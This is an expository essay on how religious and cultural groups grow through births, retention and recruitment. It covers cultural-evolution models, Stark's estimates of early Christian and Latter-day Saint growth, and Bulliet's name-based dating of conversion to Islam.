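Much of the dispute is about how far fertility will fall in the groups that now have large families. At 85% retention, Amish fertility could drop from 6.1 children per woman to about 2.4 before the population stopped growing. If fertility fell by a fifth in each generation, the population would grow for about five more generations and peak at roughly five million. Whether that made the Amish a large share of North Americans would depend on how far everyone else's fertility had fallen by then. The most useful figure to follow is completed family size for each cohort in each strict group, because national averages mix these groups with everyone else.

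Forecasters also need to know how retention changes as a group grows. Bisin and Verdier's model implies that it falls for a long time. Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran expect it to rise, according to a comment on the *Retrospective*. They argue that young people who leave the Amish take with them whatever inherited traits made them likely to go, so each generation is better suited to Amish life than the one before. Amish retention has risen, but another reader objects that this may be because the outside world has become less attractive, and that selection for conformity would not keep families large if the community's norms changed.

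The Haredim are a better test than the Amish of whether retention falls as a group grows. The Haredim are an eighth of Israelis, while the Amish are still only about a thousandth of the US population, and the model implies almost no fall in retention at that size. Younger cohorts of Haredim have left at somewhat higher rates than older ones, as the model implies, but later marriage could also explain the difference.

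Births alone can be misleading about smaller communities too. According to another comment on the *Retrospective*, St. Marys, Kansas, a stronghold of traditionalist Catholics, has more than twice the state's birth rate. Yet its population was 2,664 in 2015 and 2,652 in 2020. Some of its grown children may have left the town without leaving the faith, so measuring retention would require a survey that follows them.

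The supply of new low-fertility lifestyles is the hardest quantity to measure, because nobody can count lifestyles that do not exist yet. It can be judged indirectly from the link between parents' and children's family sizes, which should stay weak if new influences keep reaching children from outside the family. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, after allowing for social background, this link halved between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s. Most earlier studies of developed countries had found it stable or growing.

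Even the stronger links between mothers' and daughters' family sizes are modest. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that the earliest estimates, from the British upper classes, were correlations of 0.04 to 0.21. Most of the variation in family size in the general population therefore comes from something other than the mother's family size, which leaves plenty of room for new lifestyles to spread. A rebound in fertility is more likely to come from closed groups, where children meet fewer outsiders to copy.

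## Working out when recruitment outruns births

A lifestyle with few children can last for generations if people raised in large families keep adopting it. To work out how many must do so, a forecaster has to model both how people learn from their parents and how they learn from everyone else. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman did this in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), which drew on the theory of epidemics (Ram, Liberman and Feldman, 2019). Their first model, from 1973, already included both a parent's influence and a "group effect" from unrelated adults, according to Fogarty and colleagues.

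As *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* explains, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman distinguished two ways a trait can spread. One is natural selection, in which people with the trait have more children or live longer, and the other is cultural selection, in which learners favour the trait over its alternatives. A trait may be favoured by one and disfavoured by the other, and the two effects can be compared.

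### The recruitment threshold

Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976), in *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, consider a skill that a child can learn only from one parent. If that parent has the skill, the child fails to learn it with probability N. Skilled people survive at 1 + s times the rate of unskilled people. The skill can persist only if

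(1 + s)(1 − N) > 1.

Suppose the skill raises survival by a quarter and one child in ten fails to learn it. The product is 1.25 × 0.9, or 1.125, so the skill spreads until half the population has it. If one child in four failed to learn it, the product would be 0.94 and the skill would die out, even though it saves lives.

Recruitment adds one more factor. Let w be the relative fertility of people with a rare trait (their number of children divided by other people's), k the fraction of their children who keep the trait, and f the number of peers whom each of those children then recruits. A hundred carriers produce 100wk young carriers, who bring in another 100wkf. The trait's share of the population therefore rises if

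w·k·(1 + f) > 1.

A belief that halves family size has w = 0.5. Even if every child keeps it, each carrier must recruit more than one peer for the belief to spread. If only 80% of the children keep it, each must recruit more than 1.5. With a 28-year generation, halving family size subtracts about 2.5% a year from a group's growth in the share equation, and one recruit per carrier exactly offsets this.

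A group with high fertility can lose many of its adults and still increase its share. With w = 2.5 and k = 0.85, the product before any recruitment is 2.125. The group's share keeps growing unless more than about 53% of its adults leave in each generation, since 1/2.125 is about 0.47.

The group's numbers could start to fall at a much lower rate of leaving than its share does, because w only compares the group with its neighbours. If the neighbours have 1.2 children per couple, the group has three. With 85% retention, each generation of the group is 1.275 times the size of the last, so its numbers start to fall once more than 22% of adults leave. If between 22% and 53% leave, the group shrinks but still gains share.

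A simulation in *Model 6* applies the threshold to a habit such as smoking, which parents discourage and peers encourage. A child with one smoking parent has a 40% chance of taking up the habit, and a tenth of people choose a partner with the same habit as their own. While smokers are rare, each passes the habit to 0.82 children on average, so smoking would disappear if children learned only from their parents. But each young person also observes five peers and has a 10% chance of starting if at least one of them smokes, so f = 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Multiplying 0.82 by 1 + f gives 1.23, and smoking spreads from 1% of the population to about 60%. It stops there because most of the peers whom smokers could influence already smoke.

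By the same test, the world's unaffiliated (w = 0.64) would need 157 unaffiliated adults for every 100 people raised without a religion to keep pace with religious people. Pew's switching rates give only 117. The comparison is rough because the test assumes a rare group, and the unaffiliated are a quarter of the world's people.

The three quantities are easy to count twice or at the wrong time. Most people who leave the Amish do so as young adults, so a retention rate measured at age 30 already accounts for them, and f should subtract only those who leave later. Recruits also count fully only if they join before having children, because a convert of 60 adds one member to a church but will not raise children in it.

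### Why people adopt a trait

The number of recruits depends partly on how people choose what to copy. Boyd and Richerson (1985), in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, distinguish several forces. In the simplest, which they call direct bias, people prefer a trait for its own sake, perhaps because a tool works better or a story is easier to remember. If B measures that preference, the share in the next generation follows the earlier formula for one-way recruitment, with B in place of s:

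p′ = p + B·p(1 − p).

When the trait is rare, 1 − p is close to one and the share grows by a factor of 1 + B, so B plays the same role as f in the threshold. People also use their own trial and error to improve on what they have learned, which Boyd and Richerson call guided variation. Guided variation can introduce a trait where nobody has it yet, as joining without contact does in the share equation.

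Another force is copying successful people. In the simplest model, people compare their results with those of a random acquaintance and tend to switch if the acquaintance is doing better, so B is proportional to the difference in results. In *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, McElreath and Henrich (2006) test this on hybrid corn, which yielded about 20% more than existing varieties. It became available in Iowa in 1928, and nearly every farmer there was using it by 1941.

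If the log odds of adoption had risen by only 0.2 a year, adoption would have taken 29 years to rise from 5% to 95% of farmers. McElreath and Henrich find that the model needs an advantage of about 50%, which would cut the time to 12 years. They conclude that social learning magnifies differences in results. But actual adoption lagged behind the model for up to half the period and then accelerated, so copying successful farmers was probably not the only cause.

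People may also copy whatever else a successful person does. The blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes a description of an experiment from Richerson and Boyd's later book *Not by Genes Alone* (2004). People gave their opinions on student activism after hearing from an expert on the subject, an expert on the Ming dynasty, or nobody. They moved towards the experts' views, and the Ming scholar influenced them as much as the expert on activism. A trait can therefore spread through prestige even if it has nothing to do with how its carriers became prestigious.

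Conformity means copying the majority more often than chance would produce. Suppose a child learns from three people. If two of them have the trait, a child who copied one at random would adopt it with probability 2/3, but a conformist does so with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D measures the strength of conformity. If only one has it, the probability falls from 1/3 to 1/3 − D/3. Adding up the cases gives

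p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The last factor is negative whenever p is below one half, so conformity drives out rare traits and helps common ones. Conformity multiplies the frequency of a very rare trait by 1 − D in each generation. With D = 0.3, the product w·k·(1 + f) would have to exceed 1.43 instead of 1 for the trait to spread.

An attractive trait can overcome conformity once enough people have it. With both forces acting, its share rises only if

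p > ½(1 − B/D).

If B is 0.1 and D is 0.3, the trait has to reach a third of the population before it can spread unaided. If B is larger than D, it can spread from any starting share.

The effect of conformity depends on a group's share of the people a learner meets. A religion with 1% of a country's people may be the majority in a village or school, where conformity keeps children in the religion instead of drawing them away. Small groups therefore have a strong reason to live close together. Local conformity also keeps neighbouring communities different, which allows customs to spread through competition between groups.

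### Teachers with few children

The recruitment threshold counts only the recruits made by carriers' children, so it leaves out adults who influence many children other than their own. For a celibate priest, w is zero, which makes the whole product zero, yet celibate priesthoods have lasted for centuries.

Boyd and Richerson (1976), in *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, suggest that a person who has fewer children can put more time and money into influencing other people's children, and so leave more cultural "offspring". They give celibate priesthoods as a possible example. Their 1985 book develops the idea in a chapter on conflicts between cultural and genetic evolution, which ends by discussing the fall in birth rates.

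A simplified version of the argument needs two more quantities. Let v be the probability that a child learns from a parent rather than a teacher, and let z be how much more likely than other people carriers of a rare trait are to become teachers. If everyone copies faithfully, the trait spreads when

v·w + (1 − v)·z > 1.

A trait that halves family size (w = 0.5) but doubles the chance of becoming a teacher (z = 2) spreads if children learn it from teachers more than a third of the time. A celibate calling has w = 0. If children learn it from teachers a fifth of the time, it spreads only if people with the calling are more than five times as likely as others to become teachers. "Teacher" here can mean a priest, a manager, a politician or anyone else whom young people imitate.

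Boyd and Richerson argue that natural selection need not produce children who ignore such teachers, because it acts on the ability to learn from others as a whole. That ability can survive if it brings enough useful knowledge, even though some of what people learn reduces the number of children they have.

### Falling birth rates

Richerson and Boyd apply this argument to modern careers in the passages that *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes. Modern economies offer high pay and status to managers, politicians and other professionals. People who postpone marriage and children to study and work have an advantage in competing for these jobs. Others then imitate the beliefs and values of those who get them, including beliefs and values that lead to small families.

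Copying prestigious people would not always have lowered fertility. Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits* that richer people tended to have more children before birth rates fell. The argument therefore works only if something changed what successful people do, and long professional training is a plausible candidate. The blog post's author proposes an older cause, that parents with fewer children can spend more wealth on raising each child's status, and thinks it fits earlier centuries better.

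Richerson and Boyd cite the Amish and the Hutterites as groups that grew wealthy without having smaller families, because their customs block the influence of outsiders. In the formula for teachers, such customs keep v close to one. The Amish still fit this description fairly well, but Hutterite families have shrunk by more than half since the 1950s, so living apart does not guarantee large families.

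*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* calls prestige the most cited cultural explanation for the decline, but also describes one that does not depend on prestige. Relatives may encourage each other to have children slightly more than unrelated people do. As people move away for education and work, they talk less with their relatives, and the norm of large families gradually weakens. This explanation predicts that people who lose touch with their relatives will have smaller families even if they never meet anyone prestigious. The two causes are hard to separate because moving to a city often brings both.

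Valuing education may also create conditions in which low fertility can spread, as in one group of models that Wodarz and colleagues review. *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control* (Denton, Kendal and colleagues, 2023) models education together with the social spread of contraceptive use. A trait that lowers fertility can also partly make up for the lost births by helping people live longer. In a model that Kandler and colleagues cite, such a trait spreads to everyone under some forms of transmission, and the population grows.

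Wodarz and colleagues ask why death rates usually fall before birth rates do. They treat low fertility as an infection that passes from "slow" to "fast" reproducers in a population with limited room. Let r_s and r_f be the two groups' birth rates when there is plenty of room, d the death rate they share, and β the net rate at which fast reproducers become slow ones through contact. Low fertility can spread if

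R₀ = β(1 − d/r_f) / [d(1 − r_s/r_f)] > 1.

The numerator is the yearly number of recruits per slow reproducer while slow reproducers are rare. The denominator is their yearly shortfall in births. In a full population, fast reproducers have just enough children to replace those who die, so a low death rate means few births and a small shortfall.

In one pair of simulations, slow reproducers have a birth rate 20% below that of fast ones (0.064 against 0.08) and β is 0.01. Low fertility dies out when the death rate is 0.05 (R₀ = 0.4) and takes over when it is 0.005 (R₀ = 9.4). In another simulation, the average birth rate halves within two or three generations of a fall in deaths, about as fast as in some real populations. But the team chose parameters that would give roughly that speed, so the result is evidence that contagion could work quickly enough, but not that it caused the decline in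 those populations.

The link with deaths disappears in versions of the model where the population grows exponentially without limit. The explanation also works only if people with small families have more influence than people with large ones. Wodarz and colleagues find this reasonable if people with small families tend to be more economically successful, but they acknowledge that little is known about how much extra influence successful people have.

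### Religion as a contagion

Doebeli and Ispolatov (2008), in *A model for the evolutionary diversification of religions*, treat religious ideas as the things that reproduce and people as their hosts. Let C be the number of believers and S the number of people who could still be converted. If both groups have the same birth rate r and the same maximum population K, the number of believers changes at the rate

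dC/dt = rC[1 − (S + C)/K] + τSC − lC.

The first term covers births and deaths, with children taking their parents' religion. The second is conversion by contact, at a rate set by τ, and the third is loss of faith at a yearly rate l.

When a new religion appears in a full population, S is close to K and the first term is close to zero. The religion spreads if τK > l, which means that the average believer converts more than one person before losing faith. Epidemiologists use the same rule for a disease, which spreads if the average patient infects more than one other person.

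The model is much less useful for comparing conversion with births. In it, a higher birth rate among believers would not help a new religion, because the term containing r is zero when the population is full. Wodarz and colleagues avoid this by keeping births and deaths separate, so a group with fewer births becomes a smaller share of the population even when the total is constant.

Doebeli and Ispolatov mainly wanted to explain why religions split. They place each version of a religion on a line, where one position is the easiest to pass on. They also assume that people are more likely to abandon a version when many others hold it or a similar one. They reason that a large religion may develop a hierarchy that benefits a few members and burdens the rest, as when the Catholic Church of the 16th century raised money through taxes and the sale of indulgences. A small, unfamiliar version can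 then attract people disappointed by the main religion.

In their simulations, one religion divides into several if the benefit of being different outweighs the disadvantage of being harder to pass on. A religion's recruits may therefore later leave for its offshoots. A forecaster who counts the offshoots separately would then record a decline, even though the religion and its offshoots combined could be growing.

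The paper illustrates a possible mechanism but does not fit it to any religion's history. Its central assumption could also be wrong for many religions. Doebeli and Ispolatov note that common beliefs may protect the people who hold them and that rare ones may bring persecution. Either effect would make members of a large religion less likely to leave, as would conformity. Surveys could test the assumption by recording whether members become more or less likely to leave as a religion grows.

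### Do people copy ideas or rebuild them?

All these models assume that a trait stays recognisably the same as it passes from person to person. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others doubt this. In the game of telephone, a whispered message changes at almost every step. If people rebuild an idea from what they hear and what they already assume, its final form may depend more on how human minds work than on who passed it on. In that case, w, k and f would not describe the spread of any single thing.

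McElreath and Henrich offer several replies. The first concerns variation, without which selection has nothing to work on. In a model from Boyd and Richerson's book, each learner takes the average of two people's behaviour and makes some error. If V is the variation in behaviour and ε the variation that errors add, then after one generation

V′ = ½(V + ε).

Averaging halves the differences between people, but errors in learning create new ones, and V settles at ε. Inaccurate learning therefore maintains variation that averaging without errors would remove.

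Another reply accepts that minds pull ideas towards certain forms. Suppose listeners rarely repeat a vague description of a god exactly, but turn it into either a person or an impersonal force. McElreath and Henrich cite a proof by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd that, when such pulls are strong, the spread of ideas follows the same equation as the spread of distinct traits. Even a weak preference for copying believers in one version then determines which version becomes common.

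This answers the objection only if minds favour at least two versions of the belief. If everyone turned every description into a personal god, it would not matter whom they learned from, and no amount of recruitment could spread the alternative. Psychologists would have to determine which beliefs have several stable forms, because the mathematics cannot show this.

The objection is weaker for group membership. A convert may misunderstand much of a church's teaching and still attend its services, give it money and raise children in it. Forecasts of how many people belong to a religion can therefore be accurate even if its beliefs change considerably as they spread.

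### Measuring the influence of parents and peers

A more practical objection is that researchers seldom measure the quantities in these models. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, observes that after about forty years of debate, journals of sociology, politics and history contain few calculations of cultural fitness. People's reasons for choosing one trait over another also vary. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) cites the suggestion that, if everyone's reason is different, the trait's history in the whole population can look as though no force favoured it.

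Modellers often defend simple models as a way to clarify an argument. Boyd and Richerson compare theirs to parables, and McElreath and Henrich compare models to cartoons, which too much detail would spoil. This defence is fair when the models are used to explain, but forecasting also requires numbers.

For religions, censuses and surveys give w, and questions about people's upbringing give k and the number of people who join. A forecaster can therefore often tell whether a religion has passed the threshold, but surveys seldom record whether its recruits came through friends, marriage or private reading. The route matters for forecasts, because recruitment through friends should increase as membership grows, while recruitment through reading may not.

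Studies of how closely people resemble their parents and friends give a rougher guide. Tamariz and colleagues describe a survey of Stanford students, their parents and their friends that Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and two colleagues published in 1982. Both parents replied for 203 students, and two friends replied for 98. The correlation between parents and children was highest for religion, at 0.57, followed by politics, at 0.32. According to *Model 6*, students took their religious denomination more from their mothers and their political orientation more from their fathers.

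Tamariz and colleagues also found that students' religiosity followed their parents' more closely than their friends'. Yet Richerson and Boyd write in *Not by Genes Alone* that several independent studies found transmission within the family to be unimportant. The findings may differ partly because the studies measured different traits. A study of slang or music would probably find much less parental influence than a study of churchgoing.

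Correlations also measure something different from retention. Suppose that in a devout town, 90% of churchgoers' children attend church as adults, and so do 85% of other people's children. Retention is high, but the correlation between parents and children is close to zero because most of these children would have become churchgoers there anyway. If the same families moved to a secular city, retention might fall sharply. To find out how much of k comes from parents, researchers would need to follow children with similar parents in different surroundings.

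*Model 6* cites fieldwork suggesting that children first learn from their parents and later revise what they know by learning from peers and elders. A survey of teenagers may therefore find parents' influence near its peak, before most of the recruitment that f measures has happened.

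## Forecasting growth by conversion: early Christianity and the Latter-day Saints

Forecasting a religion's growth by recruitment requires a conversion rate and a reason to expect it to last. The American sociologist Rodney Stark estimated how quickly Christianity grew in the Roman Empire, and he projected the membership of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called the Mormon Church, to 2080. Joseph Smith founded this church in New York State in 1830, and it now sends tens of thousands of missionaries around the world. It publishes its membership every year, so we can compare the projection with what happened.

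### From a thousand Christians to six million

Many historians believed that Christianity could not have become as large as it was by the early fourth century without mass conversions. In *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark explains that he tested this by calculating the growth rate Christianity would have needed. He assumed 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and about 6 million in 300. That is a 6,000-fold increase in 26 decades, or 40% per decade.

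Liberal Pastor's *The Growth of Christianity* (2006) quotes the resulting totals: 7,530 Christians in the year 100, 217,795 in 200 and 6,299,832 in 300. Those are about 0.01%, 0.4% and 10.5% of an empire of 60 million people. The growth rate is 3.4% a year, almost exactly that of the Amish since 2000, who have had hardly any converts.

Only the total for 300 rests on much ancient evidence, and that evidence is loose. As Hopkins (1998) recounts in *Christian Number and Its Implications*, the historian Adolf von Harnack gathered every mention of Christians he could find. He estimated that Christians were nearly half the population of Asia Minor by the early fourth century but a negligible share in Germany. He reluctantly put their share of the whole empire at 7% to 10% between 250 and 312, and most later scholars have settled near 10%. The empire's population is also an estimate, the 1,000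 Christians in AD 40 are a guess, and the 40% is the growth rate that connects the two totals. Hopkins calls the figures in between "guesstimates, not facts".

Stark chose the growth rate to reach 6 million Christians, so reaching that number does not confirm the curve. As independent evidence, Guffey (2009) reports in *Stark statistics and early church* that the curve closely matches projections from Christian inscriptions in Rome. But as the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman notes in *Playing with the numbers of Christians*, significant physical remains begin only in the third century, so they cannot be used to test the first half of the curve.

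The estimated growth rate is not very sensitive to guesses about the number of believers. Halving Stark's total for 300 lowers his rate only from 40% to 36% per decade. Ehrman prefers to start with about 20 believers in the year 30, which would require growth of 56% per decade to reach 6 million in 312. A forecast of the total is much more sensitive to the assumed rate. A thousand Christians in AD 40 would have grown to 0.9 million by 300 at 30% per decade, and to 38 million at 50%.

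The calculation shows that Christianity could have grown this large without mass conversions, but it doesn't rule them out. Growth was probably uneven, and Hopkins points to mass desertions when the emperor Decius persecuted Christians in 250–1.

In *How fast did early Christianity grow*, Ehrman says that specialists found many flaws in Stark's reasoning and thought he used ancient sources uncritically, though Ehrman considers Stark's calculations the most significant part of the book. Hopkins warns that church leaders may have counted occasional visitors, Jewish sympathisers and people who still sacrificed to pagan gods, many of whom would not have called themselves Christians.

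Historians also disagree about where Christians lived. Patheos' *The First Christians and the Urban Thesis* (2017) reviews a book by Thomas Robinson that challenges the usual view that they were overwhelmingly townspeople. Hopkins' figures give Robinson some support, since they imply a total of about 6.4 million townspeople in the eastern empire, Rome and Carthage. If there were 6 million Christians in 300, either many of them lived in the countryside or in other western towns, or these cities had almost no pagans left.

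### Why the growth rate had to fall

If Christianity had kept growing at 40% per decade, there would have been more Christians than people in the empire by about AD 367. Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, describes Stark's curve as the result of people converting people, like the recruitment by contact in the share equation. Growth is exponential at first, but each Christian makes fewer converts as fewer people are left to convert. The number of converts per Christian is down by a tenth when Christians are 10% of the population, and by half when they are 50%.

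The table compares constant growth with a logistic curve with the same starting number and growth advantage, and with a later estimate from *How Many Christians Were There in 100 CE?* (Ehrman, 2024). Ehrman assumes growth of 300% per decade until the year 60, 60% until 100, 34% until 300 and 26% in the fourth century.

| Year | Constant 40% per decade | Logistic curve | Ehrman |
|---|---|---|---|
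| 100 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 8,400 |
| 200 | 218,000 | 217,000 | 157,000 |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 5.7 million | 2.9 million |
| 350 | 33.9 million | 21.7 million | 9.3 million |
| 400 | 182 million | 45 million | 29.5 million |

The first two curves are almost identical for 250 years, so a forecaster could not have told from early figures which one Christianity was following. By 350, only one of them implies that most of the empire was Christian.

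Ehrman expects slower percentage growth after the emperor Constantine converted in 312, because fewer people remained to convert. His totals fit this explanation closely, since in an empire of 60 million the log odds of being Christian rise by about 0.029 a year both from 100 to 300 and from 300 to 400. A logistic curve with a constant growth advantage would therefore produce the fall in growth from 34% to 26% per decade.

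The totals are too uncertain to show that Constantine's support made little difference. Ehrman's range of 25 to 35 million Christians in 400 is consistent with a fourth-century advantage of anywhere from 2.6% to 3.3%. Growth would also have slowed at different times in different places, much earlier in Asia Minor than in Germany. Historians have also fitted logistic curves to medieval conversion to Islam.

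### Friends, relatives and children

In the 1960s, Stark and John Lofland watched the first dozen Americans join the Unification Church, a new religious movement. People joined when their attachments to members outweighed their attachments to nonmembers. The church's teachings had little to do with the initial decision, and converts described belief as the main reason only later.

*The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998) reports, based on Latter-day Saint records, that about one in a thousand unannounced missionary calls led to a conversion, compared with half of the meetings arranged in the home of a Latter-day Saint friend or relative. The difference exaggerates the effect of friendship because, as Stark himself says, people who agree to such a meeting are often already interested by the time missionaries arrive. Still, the figures suggest that counting only missionaries misses much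 of the recruiting done by friends and relatives.

In this account, whom a church converts affects how many people it can convert next. Lonely people are easy to befriend but introduce few others, while a convert with many friends and relatives gives the church access to a new network. A group whose members know only each other has nobody to recruit, however attractive its beliefs are. Even a tiny church can therefore run short of potential converts if its members' friends have all joined or refused.

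People with strong commitments to another religion are also harder to convert. Across 25 Canadian metropolitan areas, Stark found a correlation of 0.60 between Latter-day Saint membership and the share of people with no religion. There may therefore be far fewer likely converts than outsiders.

Stark attributed only part of early Christian growth to conversion. He thought Christian women probably had more children than pagan women. Psephizo's *What will revival look like?* also reports his claim that Christians and pagans died at different rates in epidemics because they responded differently, with Stark stressing that Christians nursed the sick. If more pagans died, Christians would have made up a larger share of the survivors' remaining friends, which by the network account would have led to more conversions.

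If births had exceeded deaths by enough to make the Christian population grow by 1% a year, conversion would have had to supply only 2.4 of the 3.4 percentage points of yearly growth, or about 24 net converts per thousand Christians instead of 34. The ancient evidence is too thin to establish how much growth actually came from each source.

### The Latter-day Saint projection to 2080

In *The Rise of a New World Faith*, Stark (1984) argued that sociologists could watch a new world religion emerge. The Latter-day Saints had 4.64 million members in 1980. Growth of 30% per decade would bring membership to about 64 million in 2080, and growth of 50% would bring it to about 267 million. Both rates seemed cautious because membership had grown by an average of 61% per decade over the previous thirty years.

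For a while, membership exceeded even the high projection, by almost a million in 1995. But the church had grown faster in each of the three decades before 1980 than in any decade between 1850 and 1950. In the 1920s, 1930s and 1940s, membership grew by only 27% to 29% per decade, slightly less than Stark's low rate.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) reports 17,887,212 members at the end of 2025. The low projection for that date is 15.1 million and the high one is 28.8 million. Membership has grown by an average of 35% per decade since 1980, and it exceeds the low projection mostly because of growth in the early years. It grew by 67% in the 1980s, but its pace between 2017 and 2025 was equivalent to 14% per decade. To reach 64 million in 2080, it would have to grow by 2.3% every year. In 2025, with a record number of converts, it grew by 2.2%.

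In 1996, Bennion and Young made a bolder forecast of between 36.4 and 121 million members by 2020 (Stewart, 2022, *The End of Growth?*). The church reported 16.7 million members for 2020.

### Names on the rolls

Official membership includes many people who no longer consider themselves Latter-day Saints. Stewart cites a comparison of church rolls with censuses and surveys, which found that the number of people who identified with the church was about 90% of official membership in the United States but only 28% abroad. If two-fifths of members live in the United States, about 9.4 million people worldwide would call themselves Latter-day Saints. That is well below even the low projection for 2025, but Stark was projecting official membership, which probably included some former members in 1980 too.

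The rolls grow this way because the church records baptisms carefully but often does not learn that people have left. If it cannot find a member, it keeps the name on the rolls until that person would be 110. In the late twentieth century, only about a quarter of converts abroad and half of those in the United States still attended a year after baptism. Pew's switching surveys avoid this problem by asking people which religion they belong to now.

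The 2025 figures also suggest that many people stay on the rolls after they die or leave. The church added 385,490 converts and 91,835 children, but membership rose by only 377,431, so it must have removed about 100,000 names. That is 0.6% of members, less than the world's death rate of about 0.8%, even though removals also include resignations.

The number of congregations is a better guide to active membership than the official membership count. Between 1981 and 2017, official membership multiplied by 3.3 and the number of congregations by 2.3. Latin America gained 2.8 million members between 1999 and 2018 but lost 109 congregations.

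### Fewer converts and children per member

Converts made up 81% of the people added to the LDS Church in 2025. The number of converts that year broke the previous record of 330,877, set in 1990, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS Church sees a record rise in converts* (2026). But the church was much smaller in 1990, when it gained 43 converts for every thousand members, compared with 22 in 2025. Inactive members probably recruit few people, so the number of converts per active member may have fallen less.

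The number of children added has fallen further, from more than 20 per thousand members in the 1970s to about five in 2025. American Latter-day Saints aged 40 to 50 averaged 3.4 children in a 2015 Pew report, and retention was 64% in another Pew survey. The generation formula gives R = (3.4 / 2) × 0.64 = 1.09, barely above replacement. Latter-day Saint adults of all ages averaged only 2.4 children in a 2016 survey, though many of them had not finished having children. In Mexico and Brazil, Latter-day Saint women have fewer children than the national average.

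Smaller families also reduce later recruitment, because many of the children become missionaries at about 19. The average missionary also baptised fewer people, down from seven or eight a year in the 1980s to fewer than four a year between 2015 and 2019.

Too little contact with outsiders is a better explanation for this decline than a worldwide shortage of them, because Latter-day Saints are only about 0.2% of the world's population. A church leader said that only 3% to 5% of American members regularly took part in missionary work. In Stewart's surveys of seven eastern European cities, Latter-day Saint missionaries had approached 2% to 6% of people, while Jehovah's Witnesses had approached about 65%.

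Outsiders may also have become less receptive. Stewart found that the church grew more slowly in countries with higher incomes, more education and better health. He argues that these conditions do not fully explain the slower growth, because the Seventh-day Adventists, another church founded in the United States, baptised a record 1.27 million people in 2017. But nearly half of all Adventists live in Africa, where Stewart also sees the best prospects for Latter-day Saints. In early 2020, the Latter-day Saints still had 29% of their missions in the United States and Canada, which have less than 5% of the world's people.

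### Projecting contacts instead of a fixed rate

Stewart expected active membership and the number of congregations to grow by less than 1% a year in the medium term. Conversions have since recovered. Religion News Service's *How the LDS church is growing and shrinking* (2026) dates the turnaround to 2022, though its writer at first expected the recovery to fade once the pandemic backlog cleared. LDS Church Growth's *2025 Statisical Report* (2026) gives increases of 1.2% in congregations and 2.4% in stakes. Stakes are groups of congregations that need a minimum number of active men. The recovery therefore involves active participation as well as recorded membership, but it will take several years to learn how many of the new converts stay.

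Converts rose by 25% in 2025, while the number of missionaries rose by 6%. Most of the increase came from baptisms per missionary, which rose from about 4.2 to 4.9. A forecaster should therefore project the number of missionaries and active members, how many outsiders they meet, and how many of those outsiders are still open to joining. A forecaster who uses one fixed conversion rate assumes that all of these will grow in proportion to membership.

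If the number of missionaries and their success rate stayed at their 2025 levels, the church would gain about the same number of people each year instead of the same percentage. Adding 377,000 people a year would bring official membership to about 39 million by 2080, or somewhat less if deaths and resignations increased. Growing by 2.2% a year would bring it to 58 million, but if births did not rise, the yearly number of converts would have to more than triple by then.

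## Reconstructing a past conversion from names: medieval Islam

Nobody counted the people of the medieval Middle East as they converted to Islam. Arab armies took Syria, Iraq and Egypt in the 630s and early 640s, most of Iran soon afterwards, and most of Spain in the years after 711. Most of the people they conquered were Christians or followers of Zoroastrianism, Iran's old state religion. Sahner points out in *How did the Christian Middle East become predominantly Muslim?* that an Islamic society took far longer to form than an Islamic empire. Historians still disagree about when most people converted, in some regions by centuries.

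In *Contours of conversion*, Carlson finds no surviving demographic data for Syria from before the Ottoman tax registers of the sixteenth century. Muslims were a large majority by then, so the registers show the outcome of conversion but not its speed. Chronicles describe individual converts, but a few hundred stories cannot show what fraction of a population had converted by a given year. In *Conversion to Islam in the medieval period*, the American historian Bulliet (1979) tried to work out that fraction from people's names.

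### Dating a conversion from a genealogy

Medieval Muslim writers compiled biographical dictionaries, which contain short biographies of thousands of men, mostly religious scholars. Many entries give a man's ancestry as part of his name, with *ibn* meaning "son of". A scholar called Muhammad ibn Ahmad ibn Rustam, for example, had a father with a Muslim name and a grandfather with a Persian one. Bulliet took the earliest Muslim name in such a line as a sign that the family had converted.

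To date the conversion, he counted back from the scholar, allowing 34 years between a man's birth and his son's. If this invented Muhammad was born in 860, his father Ahmad was born around 826. The family had converted by then if Ahmad received his name at birth, but if he took it as an adult, the conversion came perhaps two decades later.

Wasserstein (2012), in *Where have all the converts gone?*, reports that Bulliet found 469 usable genealogies for Iran and 154 for Spain. Bulliet ordered the conversions by date, expressed the running total as a percentage, and fitted a logistic curve to it. He then divided the curve into five groups that the sociologist Everett Rogers had used to study the spread of innovations. These are innovators (the first 2.5% of adopters), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (the last 16%). The boundaries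 come from the standard deviations of a bell curve, so they group people only by how early they converted and do not show that the people in each group had anything else in common.

Conversion dates estimated from names depend on the assumed length of a generation. *Islamization and Acculturation at the Time of ʻUmar II (717-720)* (Lev, 2021) describes a tombstone from Aswan in southern Egypt, dated 857, for a man named Muhammad whose father had the Greek name Yuhannis. The historian Christian Décobert assumed a generation of 25 years and a lifespan of 40 years, and concluded that Yuhannis converted between 792 and 832. With a generation of 34 years, Yuhannis would have been born nine years earlier.

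A small error in the assumed length of a generation accumulates over several generations. If the first Muslim in a family lived four generations before the scholar in the dictionary, assuming 34 years per generation instead of 25 dates the conversion 36 years earlier. Wasserstein suspects that even 34 years is considerably too short for Spain, in which case Spanish families converted earlier than Bulliet's curve suggests.

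### The dates for five regions

Later writers summarise Bulliet's dates as follows:

| Region | Arab conquest | Timing of conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 640s | limited before 750; 80% or more by about 950 |
| Iraq | 630s | half in the 880s; nearly 90% by the end of the tenth century |
| Syria | 630s | most conversions between the late eighth and mid-tenth centuries |
| Egypt | about 640 | few before 700; half in the tenth century |
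| Spain | from 711 | half in about 960 |

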